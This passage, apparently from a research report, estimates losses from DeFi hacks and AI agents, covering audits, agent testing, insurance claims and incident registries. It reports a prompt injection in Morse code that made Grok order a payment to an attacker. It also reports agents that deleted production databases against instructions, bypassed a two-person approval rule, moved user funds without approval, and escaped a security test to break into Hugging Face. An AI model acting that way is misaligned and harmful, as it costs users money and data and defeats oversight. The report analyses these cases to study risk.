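How much money comes back depends largely on who stole it. A thief who fears arrest or cannot easily launder the money has a reason to accept a 10% bounty, but hackers working for North Korea have little reason to. Sypalo and Syrotin attribute only four incidents in early 2026 to North Korea, but those four account for 45% of the money stolen. The four thefts averaged $150 million each, compared with $3.3 million for the others. The largest thefts may therefore be the least likely to end in a negotiated return, although a freeze can still recover part of the money, as in the KelpDAO case.

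Suppose a protocol loses $100 million and has a 10% chance of recovering 90% of it. The expected recovery is $9 million, so the expected net loss is $91 million. But the actual net loss will be either $10 million or $100 million, and a protocol that set aside $91 million would be $9 million short nine times out of ten. An average recovery rate is adequate for estimating expected annual losses over many incidents, but a forecaster estimating losses in a very bad year should assume that little or nothing comes back.

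### What can an agent's user reverse?

Many agents act through systems that are easier to reverse than a blockchain:

| What the agent did | How to reverse it | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Paid by card | Card dispute | Deadlines, and doubt over whether the user authorized the payment |
| Sent a bank transfer | Recall request | The money may be gone, or the recipient may refuse |
| Deleted or changed data | Restore a backup | Newer work is lost, and the agent may have deleted the backup too |
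| Sent a stablecoin | Freeze by the issuer | The issuer may refuse or act too late |
| Sent bitcoin or ether | Usually none | The recipient has to agree to return it |

A card dispute can be closer to compensation than to recovery. If an agent orders the wrong equipment and the merchant has already shipped it, a refund moves the loss to the merchant unless the goods come back. The refund can count as a recovery for the company using the agent, but not in a forecast of losses across the whole economy.

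Mistaken crypto transfers are sometimes reversible. Wu and colleagues describe how Tether can freeze USDT that someone accidentally sent to an unusable address, destroy it and issue replacement coins. That could help a company whose agent got an address wrong. *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022) proposes new kinds of token that would let someone freeze and reverse disputed transfers. Even with these tokens, there might be too little left to recover if a thief exchanged stolen stablecoins for ordinary money before the freeze.

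Thefts that are quickly reversed can also go unrecorded. In November 2026 an attacker transferred $49.3 million of property tokens from the lending service RNT Lend and related accounts, and the issuer took them back. DefiLlama lists a loss of only $954,703, the amount of other assets taken. Counting the property tokens as stolen and recovered would give a recovery rate of 98% instead of zero. A company that cancels an agent's mistaken payment the same day may never record a loss, so a recovery rate for agents will depend on how soon after a payment a loss is counted.

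Some losses cannot be recovered. A thief who returns a stolen customer database may keep a copy, and a company cannot get back the hours its website was down or the time its staff spent on repairs. A forecast should therefore apply the recovery rate only to money and other assets that someone could return. Suppose an agent's mistake costs a company $60,000 in wrong payments and $40,000 in downtime. If the bank recovers three quarters of the payments, the company still loses $55,000, having recovered only 45% of the total.

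## Do audits reduce losses?

Of the 218 hacks in Beyer's list, 105 hit protocols that had already had a public audit. This is not evidence against audits unless we also know how many audited protocols were not hacked. The largest study with controls finds no clear difference in hack rates between audited protocols and similar unaudited ones.

### What an audit covers

A smart-contract audit examines a fixed version of the code, within a scope that the auditor and the client agree on. *Auditing Smart Contracts* (Landsman, Lyandres and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual steps. Auditors read the code, scan it for common errors, and run it in a controlled environment. They also look for ways to profit by abusing the protocol's financial rules. The developers then fix the problems and the auditors test again, so the process takes weeks or months. The final report lists flaws by severity instead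 of giving a pass or a fail.

Audits are usually voluntary, auditors need no license, and the work has no generally accepted standard. Feng, Hitsch and colleagues (2023) found that audits can detect flaws in a contract's logic and in its interactions with other DeFi services, but that clients do not always make the fixes.

Many attacks exploit weaknesses outside the audited code. Gattermayer and colleagues studied 135 incidents from the first half of 2026 and found earlier audits for 68 of them. In 46 of the 68, the attacker used something outside the scope of every audit they found. The attacker of the betting site Polymarket used another company's script on the website, and the attacker of the Taiko bridge used a signing key held off the blockchain. These 46 incidents account for 94% of the money lost in the 68, or 72% without the KelpDAO and Drift thefts.

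Another 20 attacks exploited code or logic that an audit had covered. The median age of the relevant audits was 18 months, but at Makina Finance and Ekubo, auditors had reviewed the affected version less than six months before the attack. Two of the three researchers work at ack3, which sells reviews that extend beyond the agreed scope, so they have a commercial interest in finding that ordinary scopes are too narrow.

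Code can also change after an audit. The Nomad bridge lost $190 million in 2022 because someone had called a setup function with the wrong value during an upgrade, which made the bridge accept every message as valid. In *SoK: Root Causes of $1 Billion Loss*, Rezaei, Eshghie and colleagues use the case to show how a protocol can fail without a classic coding bug. In *On-Chain Risk Signals*, Parhizkari, Iannillo and colleagues found that about half of the attacks on 220 hacked projects came within ten days of the project creating new contracts.

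### Audit findings compared with hacks

Beyer compares the hacks with 23,818 findings from the public audit reports of 22 firms. Logic errors, poor code quality and missing input checks account for 37.6% of the findings but only 3.8% of the losses. Stolen keys, phishing and compromised suppliers caused about 47% of the losses but hardly appear in the findings.

Auditors may be looking for the right things despite this mismatch. When an auditor finds a flaw and the developers fix it, thieves can't exploit it. A kind of flaw that audits handle well would therefore appear often in audit reports but cause few losses, as logic errors do. The same pattern would also appear if auditors were reporting harmless problems, and 60% of the findings are in the two lowest severity classes.

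The 105 hacks of audited protocols make up 48% of the incidents and about 55% of the losses. A third of the losses at audited protocols come from one theft at the exchange Bybit, where the thieves deceived the people who approved transfers. An auditor had reviewed the contract but not the approval screen those people used. Without Bybit, audited protocols' share of the losses falls to about 45%.

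Beyer states that nine of the twelve largest of these cases had causes outside the normal scope of an audit. The number is eight by Beyer's own categories, because the theft from FEI and Rari used reentrancy, a well-known coding flaw that lets an attacker call a contract again before it has updated its records. The number may be lower still, because a thorough review of Beanstalk's voting rules might have caught the weakness that let an attacker borrow enough voting tokens to take over the protocol.

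Beyer concludes that audits are "narrowly effective but broadly incomplete". That may be right, but Beyer works at Oak Security, which sells audits, and the data cannot show that audits are effective even within their scope.

### Why the audited share is not an audit effect

The missing number is the share of comparable protocols that had an audit, whether or not anyone hacked them. With it, the relative risk is easy to calculate:

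relative risk = (audited hacks / unaudited hacks) ÷ (audited protocols / unaudited protocols)

Suppose there are 10,000 comparable protocols and 8,000 have been audited. The 105 hacks of audited protocols are then a rate of 1.3%, and the 113 hacks of unaudited protocols are a rate of 5.7%, so audited protocols have about 77% less risk. If only 3,000 have been audited, the rates are 3.5% for audited protocols and 1.6% for unaudited ones, so audited protocols have more than twice the risk.

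| Comparable protocols with an audit | Implied risk for audited protocols |
|---|---|
| 80% | 77% lower |
| 73% | 65% lower |
| 48% | About the same |
| 46% | 9% higher |
| 30% | 117% higher |

Two of these shares come from counts of protocols. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks*, by Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, found audits for 73% of 776 protocols on two blockchains in 2022. Landsman and colleagues found that 46% of 4,108 protocols launched from 2020 to early 2025 had an audit before launch. Using the second count instead of the first changes the estimated effect of audits from a large benefit to a slight harm. Neither count properly matches Beyer's list, which includes 31 hacks of exchanges, wallets and custody companies.

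The share of hacks that hit audited protocols is also unstable, at 70% in 2023 and 29% in 2025. If 46% of comparable protocols had an audit in both years, these shares would imply that audits nearly tripled the risk of a hack in 2023 and halved it in 2025. More likely, the mix of victims changed or rekt.news changed how it recorded audits.

*ASRI* (2026), an index of risk in crypto markets, currently measures smart-contract risk as the percentage of protocols without an audit. Auditing a tiny protocol therefore lowers the index as much as auditing the largest one. The paper justifies this measure by citing a strong correlation between missing audits and hacks, but some studies find a positive correlation and others a negative one.

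### Which protocols buy audits?

Protocols that buy audits differ in design, size and purpose from those that do not. In Landsman and colleagues' data, 25% of audited protocols rely on price feeds or other outside data, compared with 12% of unaudited ones. Audited protocols are also twice as likely to run on several blockchains, and their typical deposits soon after launch are about four times as large. They are more often lending services, which have about four times the odds of a hack even after adjusting for other features.

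All of these differences would make audits look less effective than they are. But careful developers may also be more likely to pay for an audit, which would have the opposite effect because their protocols would have fewer flaws anyway.

In a simple comparison, Zhou and colleagues found that attackers had hit 23 of 563 audited protocols (4.1%) and 33 of 213 unaudited ones (15.5%), nearly a fourfold difference. They call this a rough approximation. They also recorded which protocols had been audited in June 2022, after the hacks, which could bias the result either way. A protocol that shut down after an early hack never had time to buy an audit, while one that survived may have bought its first audit because of the hack. In a separate statistical model of past incidents, they found no strong evidence that audits and emergency pauses together reduced the harm.

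Landsman and colleagues avoid the timing problem by counting only audits before launch. In their first comparison, audited protocols had about 36% higher odds of a hack after adjusting for size, sector and other features. When they matched 1,425 audited protocols with 1,425 similar unaudited ones, the difference shrank to 16% higher odds and was no longer statistically significant (95% interval from about 18% lower to 62% higher). If the matching removed selection bias, a fourfold benefit from audits is very unlikely, but a small one is still possible.

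Matching can only balance features that someone has measured, so Landsman and colleagues also used an event that raised demand for audits. In August 2022, the FBI advised investors to check whether a DeFi protocol had been audited. They assume that this put the most pressure on protocols whose users vote on decisions, and they estimate the effect of audits from the extra audits those protocols bought. The idea is sensible, but the standard error is about four times as large as the estimate, so the result is compatible with almost any effect.

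These tests count every kind of hack, including those that no code review could prevent. If audits stopped a third of attacks on code, and those attacks made up half of all hacks, the total would fall by only 17%, which is within the matched interval. Audits could therefore help prevent attacks on code without producing a clear difference in the overall hack rate.

### Do better auditors help?

Landsman and colleagues also conclude that audits by top-tier firms, the three with the largest market share at the time, are associated with fewer hacks. However, there is no significant difference between top-tier and other auditors after a standard correction for selection.

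The favorable result relies on the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Landsman and colleagues argue that ChatGPT let teams with public code repositories check more of their own work, so fewer of them hired top-tier auditors. Hacks of those protocols then rose relative to others, which they attribute to the missing audits. But attackers could also use ChatGPT to read public code, so hacks could have risen even if top-tier audits made no difference. Landsman and colleagues also describe the estimated reduction in losses as significant, although their table shows that it is not. A further test, based on which blockchains each protocol uses, does support the favorable result.

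The evidence on bug bounties has similar problems. Bounties pay outside researchers to report flaws, usually after launch, so they can cover changes that an earlier audit missed. The simplest estimate is that a bounty lowers the chance of a hack by 0.4 percentage points. The estimate based on ChatGPT's release is 28 points, which is hard to believe when only 4% of protocols were hacked within six months of launch. Using the release to study both auditors and bounties is also a problem, because if it changed teams' choice of auditor and their use of bounties, it cannot isolate the effect of either.

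*Auditing decentralized finance (DeFi) protocols* (Lyandres, 2024), another summary of the project, is more cautious, and its reading is probably safer. It calls the evidence descriptive, reports no significant link between an audit at launch and later hacks or losses, and does not claim that top-tier audits reduce hacks.

### Audits can increase the amount at stake

An audit that makes a hack less likely may still not reduce the expected loss, because it may also attract deposits and so put more money at risk. In *Auditing decentralized finance*, Bhambhwani and Huang (2023) studied 316 of the largest protocols and found that total value locked (TVL) rose significantly after a protocol's first audit. Protocols with more or better auditors also held more money and lost less of it after the collapse of Terra.

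The study measures users' confidence, not hacks, so it doesn't estimate how well audits work. It does show how an audit can affect the amount of money at risk. Suppose an unaudited protocol holds $10 million and has a 4% chance each year of losing everything, for an expected annual loss of $400,000. If an audit halves that chance but the protocol then attracts another $10 million, the expected annual loss is still $400,000. Each depositor's expected loss per dollar has halved, but a forecast of total losses would not change.

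### What automated tools catch

Auditors and developers also use tools that scan code for known types of flaw. Beyer summarizes two studies of these tools. Perez and Livshits (2021) examined 23,327 contracts that six tools had flagged as vulnerable, and found that attackers had exploited fewer than 2%. A small number of contracts held most of the money actually at risk. Chaliasos and colleagues (2024) tested five tools on 127 large attacks, and found that the tools would have prevented only a minority of them. The tools do not look for the kinds of attack that did the most damage.

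The tools therefore flag many contracts that nobody attacks and miss many of the attacks that matter, so the number of flaws a scanner reports is a poor guide to expected losses. But the 2% figure may be too low for the future, because AI agents have made small targets much cheaper to attack.

A study by Rezaei and colleagues helps explain why the tools miss so much. It examined 50 of the most damaging attacks between 2022 and 2025, excluding cases that involved only stolen keys or human error. Ordinary coding mistakes were the root cause of only 28%. The rest were split equally among flawed financial design, failures in governance or upgrades, and dependence on outside services. In the Euler theft, for example, the code did what its developers intended, but the design let an attacker profit from liquidations.

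Continuous monitoring could replace one-time audits. Parhizkari and colleagues calculate a daily risk score from signs such as new contracts and failed transactions. The score flagged 86% of hacked projects a day before the attack, and 78% of its warnings were correct. But the test used 220 hacked projects and 200 others, and hacks are far rarer in practice. These figures imply that the score also flagged about a quarter of the unhacked projects. If one project in 1,000 were attacked the next day, only about one warning in 300 would be correct. That might be good enough to choose which projects to examine first, but not to decide when to shut one down.

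### Testing an AI agent

The closest counterpart to an audit is testing an agent before a company relies on it. Testers might give a purchasing agent a set of invoices, some of them fake, and count how many fakes it pays. They might also try to trick it into revealing passwords or exceeding its budget. The DeFi evidence doesn't directly show how well such tests work, but two weaknesses of audits seem likely to apply to these tests too.

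The label "audited" hides what an audit of a protocol did not cover, and a certificate that called an agent "tested" would do the same. For example, a test of how an agent handles invoices gives no information about who can change its instructions or steal the password to its payment account. Gattermayer and colleagues recommend that audit reports identify the exact code reviewed, the parts left out, and the accounts with special powers. For agents, the equivalent would be the model version, the instructions, the connected tools and the spending limits.

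Changes made after testing are probably a bigger problem for agents than for DeFi, because a company can replace an agent's model or connect it to a new database in an afternoon. An agent that passed its test when it could only read invoices may be much easier to trick once it also reads email from strangers. A certificate should therefore expire after any such change, although retesting after frequent updates would be expensive.

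Agents are also less predictable than smart contracts. A contract gives the same result whenever it starts in the same state and receives the same input, but an agent may refuse a fake invoice on one run and pay it on the next. Passing a test once is therefore weak evidence that an agent will pass it again.

If an agent completes n independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 / n. After 300 clean runs, the true rate could still be as high as 1%, or 200 bad payments a year for an agent that makes 20,000. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs, and the result would apply only to the kinds of invoice in the test.

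Variation between runs also helps attackers, because they can keep trying. If a trick works 1% of the time and each attempt is independent, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success. Even an average score of 99% would therefore offer little protection against a persistent thief. Limiting repeated attempts may protect better than slightly improving the score.

### Can test scores set insurance prices?

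Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers use test scores as "quasi-actuarial data" to help set premiums. They compare this with penetration testing, in which a company hires people to attack its own computer systems. Loss data on agents go out of date quickly, but an insurer can test a new agent before the policy starts and again after each update.

This is a good reason to collect scores, but scores don't measure losses. Suppose agent A pays 4% of the fake invoices in a test and agent B pays 2%. If fake invoices account for half of agent A's expected losses, switching to agent B lowers the total by only 25%, because the test did not cover the other half. If the company trusts agent B more and doubles its spending limit, expected losses could rise. Developers can also train an agent to do well on a known test without making it safer in other situations.

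According to Trout and colleagues, agents' reliability is improving more slowly than their capability. An agent's score on difficult tasks could therefore rise while the losses from its occasional failures grow, since companies will give more capable agents more important work. Tests of consistency and resistance to tricks are more relevant to premiums, but insurers would still need claims data to know how much a given score should affect the price.

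Insurers are in a good position to collect data on whether testing AI agents reduces losses. Most records of DeFi hacks include only the victims, so the share of hacked projects that had been audited is hard to interpret. An insurer also knows which customers had no losses. It could record each agent's test score, permissions and spending limit at the start of a policy, then compare claims among similar agents with different scores. It could also choose at random which customers receive a more thorough test, which would largely remove the selection problem that makes the value of DeFi audits hard to measure.

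## What have autonomous agents lost so far?

Public lists now describe hundreds of incidents involving AI agents, but few entries include a dollar amount. The published dollar losses total either about $200,000 or more than $6 billion, depending mainly on whether one theft from the crypto exchange Binance counts as an agent loss.

### Hundreds of incidents, few amounts

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed of these lists. Kumar and colleagues searched 17 types of source, including security advisories, press reports and legal records. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and early September 2026. They distinguish realized harm, in which someone suffered a consequence, from a demonstration that harm was possible. In their main group of 336 records, a generative AI system itself took the action, and 81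 of these records (24%) involved realized harm.

That 24% mostly reflects how much research people published, so it is not a failure rate. In 242 of the 336 records, researchers reported or demonstrated a weakness, and only three of those cases harmed anyone. The other 94 were accidents or attacks outside research, and 78 of them did harm. Without the ten largest sources, the overall share rises to 40%.

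When Kumar and colleagues reweighted their whole catalog so that each level of autonomy had the same mix of records, 42% of the records for assistants and 45% of those for fully autonomous systems involved harm. The gap was much wider before reweighting, at 8% and 54%, largely because research findings make up 92% of the assistant records and only 44% of the fully autonomous ones.

The registry contains 92 failures with no attacker, and 87 of them did real harm. Nearly half of the 92 involve physical machines run by non-generative AI. The main group has 38 failures with no attacker, and the 34 that were harmful make up 42% of the group's harmful cases. Team errors caused a much smaller share of DeFi losses, less than 1% of the money lost, although a share of cases and a share of money are not directly comparable.

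Kumar and colleagues did not analyze the size of financial losses because too few sources reported it. They also warn against using the registry to estimate failure rates, since it doesn't count agents that ran without trouble. One record may cover a single victim or a campaign with many victims. They disclose a conflict of interest, as their employer sells agent-security products.

A longer list can still be incomplete. In *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) collected 695 incidents from two public databases, but they define agents broadly enough to include a chatbot that declared its love for a journalist. They also checked a sample of 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study. At that rate, the search missed about 230 incidents, a third as many as it found.

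METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers a narrower group of 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, scores how far each agent overstepped and how much it concealed, but not what the incident cost. Eighteen of the cases come from METR's own tests and 21 from documents that the AI company Anthropic published about its models. Companies that describe their models' misbehavior in detail will therefore supply more cases than those that don't.

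*Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a study by the security company Cyera, looks for damage done without an attacker. It starts from 7,246 reports, verifies 344 that are relevant to businesses, and counts 188 in which an agent did the harm by itself. Its categories add up to 218, perhaps because some cases fall into more than one. It gives 19 cases of financial harm in the text but 10 in a chart. Even 19 is only about a tenth of the 188. Cyera sells security products, so it benefits if companies see agents as dangerous.

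| Source | What counts | Cases | Tests and research findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Failures between people and deployed AI systems | 695 | Excluded |
| Kumar and colleagues | Agent-related harms, flaws and demonstrations | 487 | 285 |
| Halamish and Tokarev | Damage to companies with no attacker | 188 | Not given |
| METR | Agents acting against users' intentions | 44 | At least 18 |

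The lists overlap, so adding these counts together would count some incidents more than once. At least three of the lists include the incident in which Replit's coding agent deleted a database.

Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January through November 2025 and a sharp rise from December, when companies began to adopt more autonomous coding tools. The rise could mean that each agent fails more often, that companies run more agents, or that people have started to report failures.

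### A tricked wallet and a runaway bill

The best-documented priced case of agent manipulation happened in May 2026. Grok, the AI chatbot on the social network X, had a crypto wallet that a service called Bankr had created for it automatically. Bankr's own agent, Bankrbot, makes payments when users ask for them in public posts. CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* describes how the attacker apparently combined the two:

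1. The attacker gave Grok's wallet a membership token, which expanded what the wallet could transfer.
2. The attacker posted a message to Grok in Morse code.
3. Grok translated the message into a plain payment instruction addressed to Bankrbot.
4. Bankrbot treated Grok's reply as a valid order and sent 3 billion DRB tokens to the attacker.

Sources disagree about the value of even this simple theft. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* values the tokens at about $150,000, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* gives about $200,000. *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026), an entry in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) incident monitor, which uses AI-generated summaries, gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000 in one paragraph and $155,000 to $180,000 in the next.

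Bankr's developer said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the rest was still under discussion. If that share applies to the original value, the net loss was between $30,000 and $40,000. An earlier version of Bankrbot had ignored replies from Grok to prevent this kind of trick, but the developers left the rule out when they rewrote the agent.

Published loss figures are even rarer for agent errors. Halamish and Tokarev mention a $47,000 incident and say that limits on spending and on repeated requests would have reduced the loss to $200. They class it as a financial loss, a category that includes runaway computing bills as well as bad trades.

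One user reported asking Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to close a crypto trading position. According to the user, the agent moved about 1,446 USDT (roughly $1,446) from an ordinary wallet to an account for riskier trades. Nobody had approved the transfer, but the money stayed in the user's own accounts. A forecaster should count this as an unsanctioned action, but should count the $1,446 as a loss only if the user later lost it in trading.

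### What did the deleted databases cost?

In April 2026 an AI agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The founder's account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* (Crane), says the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it deleted the backups too. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours.

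The OECD entry also records significant data loss, but most or all of the data was recovered. PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway, restored the database from separate disaster backups, according to 6abc's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Tom's Hardware reported that the recovery was apparently complete. The lasting losses were therefore the outage, the staff time and any business that the rental companies lost. None of these accounts includes a monetary estimate of those losses.

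The cause is also uncertain. According to the OECD entry, the agent misinterpreted a routine task, which would make the deletion an agent error. Halamish and Tokarev say it overrode explicit safety instructions, which would make it an unsanctioned action. Forecasters who estimate these two categories separately could classify the same deletion differently.

The Replit case is clearer because the agent had been told to change nothing. But it doesn't help much in estimating severity, because neither Kumar and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues give a dollar loss. The same is true of an outage at Amazon. Wang and colleagues report that Amazon's Kiro agent, while fixing a bug, bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes and took a cloud service in mainland China offline for about 13 hours. That outage may have cost customers more than the Grok theft and the $47,000 incident combined,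 but it would be missing from a list of losses with known dollar amounts.

### Did AI cause the Moonwell loss?

Moonwell's $1.78 million loss in February 2026 would be the largest of these cases with a dollar figure, apart from Binance. Protos' *DeFi, meet Claude* reports that a core contributor submitted the faulty price-feed change with Claude Opus 4.6 as co-author. The OECD's monitor goes further and attributes the loss to AI-generated code in its headline, *AI-Generated Code Error Causes $1.78M Loss in DeFi Protocol Moonwell* (2026).

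The evidence doesn't fully support the headline. A co-author credit shows that the contributor used AI, but not whether the contributor or the AI made the mistake. Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Moonwell lending protocol suffers $1.78 million loss after second oracle misconfiguration* notes that the security auditor who first blamed Claude later softened the criticism, saying that even senior developers could have made the same error.

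A pricing error in November 2025 had already left Moonwell with almost $3.7 million of bad debt, about twice as much as the February error did. Protos counts three price-feed failures in six months, with more than $7 million of bad debt in total. If people caused the others without AI, the February loss may be better evidence about how Moonwell checked its changes than about AI.

The Moonwell loss did not, strictly speaking, come from an autonomous agent, because a person submitted the change and Claude had no control over the protocol's funds. Kumar and colleagues would probably classify it as a person acting on AI output, which is outside their main group.

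The $1.78 million may also understate the damage, because it covers only the bad debt left with the protocol. Borrowers lost 1,096 tokens of collateral in the liquidations, worth about $2.4 million at the market price of about $2,200 each. Adding the two amounts would count some of the loss twice, because borrowers who lost their collateral kept the money they had borrowed.

### Binance: $6.3 billion or nothing?

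On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance. The FBI blames a North Korean hacking group, and North Korea rejects the claim. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarizes the account that Binance published five days later:

- In June, an engineer on the team that maintains Binance's wallets clicked a malicious advertisement and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing software. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the engineer's credentials. But the attackers had learned who worked on the wallets.
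- In September, a second engineer attended a fake job interview and downloaded an "assignment" that contained malware.
- On October 20, the attackers used the second engineer's computer to reach an internal AI tool, and used that tool to break into the computers of the first engineer and a third.
- On October 29, they logged on to the third engineer's computer and used credentials stolen from the first to run a program that emptied the wallets.

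The first large transfers took four minutes, but others continued for nearly four hours, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). Binance had about $2.85 billion frozen by November 3 and promised to repay its customers.

Press reports differ widely on AI's role in the theft. One headline was *It Turns Out Binance’s $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding* (Landymore, 2026), with "vibe coding" meaning letting AI write software. Landymore says the first engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool in June. But the infected program was Homebrew, Binance replaced the engineer's computer, and the attackers still needed the fake interview three months later.

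According to Binance, the AI tool helped the thieves reach two computers, and they then used stolen credentials to get from there to the wallets. Constantin (2026) gives the same sequence in the timeline of *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*. However, Constantin begins the article by saying that the thieves used the tool to take control of the wallets, which is more than Binance's account supports. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, responded to the theft by saying that AI is making hacking "so much easier" (24/7 Wall St., *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack*, 2026), but this general comment doesn't identify any step that the attackers carried out with AI of their own.

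In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, offers a narrower reading, arguing that the new element was the victim's AI, not the attackers'. The other steps were a poisoned software installer, a fake recruiter, a malicious file, reused credentials and a permission that was too broad. "None of it required a model," Segal said. His reading fits Binance's account well, but Cybore sells a system for spotting suspicious activity on video calls, so it stands to gain from attention to fake interviews.

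Segal's reading doesn't establish whether the theft would have succeeded without the AI tool. The attackers already controlled one engineer's computer and might have found another way to reach the others, or the tool may have had access that nothing else on that computer did. It is also unclear whether the tool acted as an autonomous agent or gave the attackers a way in, as any compromised office software might.

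The amount to count as an agent loss therefore depends on a rule that the forecaster has to choose:

| Rule for counting | Gross ($ billion) | Net of frozen funds ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole loss, if an AI tool played any part | 6.30 | 3.45 |
| The loss times the chance that it needed the AI tool, here set at 20% | 1.26 | 0.69 |
| An equal share for each of six steps | 1.05 | 0.58 |
| Only losses that an agent caused by its own action | 0 | 0 |

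The zero holds only if the tool did not act by itself, and the last column holds only if all the frozen money returns to Binance. Equal shares are the hardest to defend because the result depends on how many steps someone divides the story into. Splitting the fake interview into two steps would cut AI's share from $1.05 billion to $900 million.

The right rule depends on the purpose of the forecast. An insurer that covers Binance against theft has to consider the full $6.3 billion, whatever the cause. A company deciding whether to connect an AI tool to its engineers' computers wants to know how much risk the tool adds. The second rule is the best in principle for that decision, but the 20% is a guess, and Binance's account doesn't give enough detail for an estimate.

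Forecasters also need to use the same rule in every case to decide which losses count. The strictest rule excludes Moonwell and Binance, leaving the Grok theft and the $47,000 incident, for a gross total of about $200,000 to $250,000. Counting every loss in which AI played any part adds Moonwell's $1.78 million and all of Binance's $6.3 billion.

The loosest rule could add still more. The OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026) treats over $600 million of thefts, including those from KelpDAO and Drift, as an AI incident, citing the use of AI for deception and for finding flaws. But an attacker who uses AI to polish a fraudulent message might have succeeded without it, so the full amount is a poor estimate of the losses AI added.

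### Insurers have seen few claims

Insurance claims are useful because insurers have to put a dollar amount on each loss they cover. The cyber insurer Resilience found no losses in the first half of 2026 that it could attribute to attack methods specific to AI, such as tricking a model or misusing an agent. Risk & Insurance's *Human Error, Not AI Agents, Is Driving Cyber Losses So Far* (2026) reports that 85.3% of the losses came from people who believed a fraudulent voice, message or request, up from 17.7% two years earlier. Resilience's clients are mid-size and large companies with average annual revenue of about $2 billion.

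This is good evidence that attacks on agents were not yet a major cost for those clients, but weaker evidence about AI in general. If a criminal used AI to clone an executive's voice and persuaded an employee to send money, the loss would probably count as deception of a person. So AI could have contributed to the 85.3%, but the figures don't show whether it did.

Claims data can also omit an agent's own mistakes. A company may absorb a small loss because it is below the policy's deductible or because the policy covers only attacks. The average claim was about $470,000, more than twice the highest estimate for the Grok theft. Resilience had no business interruption claims in that half-year, so its figures would not include outages like the one at PocketOS.

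Finding zero claims also doesn't show that the risk is zero. By the 3 / n rule for clean test runs, if 1,000 independent policies had no such claim in a half-year, the true rate could still be as high as about three per 1,000 over that period. The actual limit depends on how many policies Resilience had.

As in DeFi, a quiet period is weak evidence of low risk. Among Resilience's clients, the share of losses that began at a supplier fell from 81.5% in the first half of 2024 to 2.3% in the first half of 2026. Resilience attributes the drop to the absence of a very large supplier incident, not to lower risk. Losses from agents could follow the same pattern if many companies depend on the same agent.

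Resilience expects the lack of AI claims to end. It points to an agent-run attack called JADEPUFFER, a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig says an AI carried out from start to finish without a human operator. It also cites an unsanctioned action, in which an OpenAI model escaped from a security test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, though no criminal had set it that task. Resilience gives no dollar loss for either incident.

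### Missing losses and what to forecast from

Publicly known losses are a biased sample of all losses from agents. Anyone could see the payment from Grok's wallet and Moonwell's bad debt on the blockchain, but PocketOS's founder chose to describe what happened there. A company that quietly restores its data has little reason to publish the cost. This probably explains why so many of the cases with a monetary figure involve crypto, even though data deletion by coding agents is the largest group in Cyera's count of real-world damage.

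The databases miss many public cases as well. Wang and colleagues compared incidents with "agent" in the title and found 20 in one database and 16 in the other, with only six in both, so together the databases contain 30. If they were compiled independently, a standard estimate of the total would be 20 × 16 / 6, or about 53. The true total could be higher, because both databases rely on press coverage and tend to include the same well-known cases. This method also doesn't count incidents that nobody made public.

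METR says it cannot rule out that companies failed to notice or report much more severe incidents. After the Hugging Face breach, METR called for independent investigations of agents' misbehavior, according to The Decoder. Investigators with access to a company's records could also establish what an incident cost, which press reports rarely do.

For now, these records can show that a type of loss happens and how. They don't provide a rate per agent, and they include too few loss amounts to fit a curve like those for DeFi. Even the better-known cases provide only some of the terms in the formula for annual net loss. Grok's case gives an amount and a provisional recovery rate of 80%, but one theft is too little evidence to forecast future recoveries. At PocketOS, the agent destroyed the whole database and Railway apparently restored it all, but the cost of the 30-hour outage is missing. Neither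 case includes the number of similar agents that ran safely.

A more useful incident record would include what the agent could access, what the owner lost and recovered, and whether the loss would have happened without the agent. It would also total the losses that agents caused by their own actions separately from those in which an AI tool was only one step. On the evidence so far, the Binance case belongs in the second group.

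## Which causes of DeFi losses also apply to agents?

There have been too few agent incidents to estimate loss rates from them, so a forecaster has to borrow some figures from DeFi. A DeFi figure is useful only if its causes also apply to agents. DeFi's hack rate, for example, depends on thieves being able to read every contract's balance, but outsiders cannot see the balances that most companies' agents control.

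Five conditions matter most: who selects the target, what limits a single loss, whether a failure repeats, who pays, and how fast the system changes. Each affects a different part of the loss formula, and some matter for only one or two of the four loss channels.

### Who selects the target?

Thieves look for the most money they can take for their effort, but an agent can make mistakes wherever it is working, including on files no thief would want. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes an agent that destroyed a year of lecture notes as well as the syllabus.

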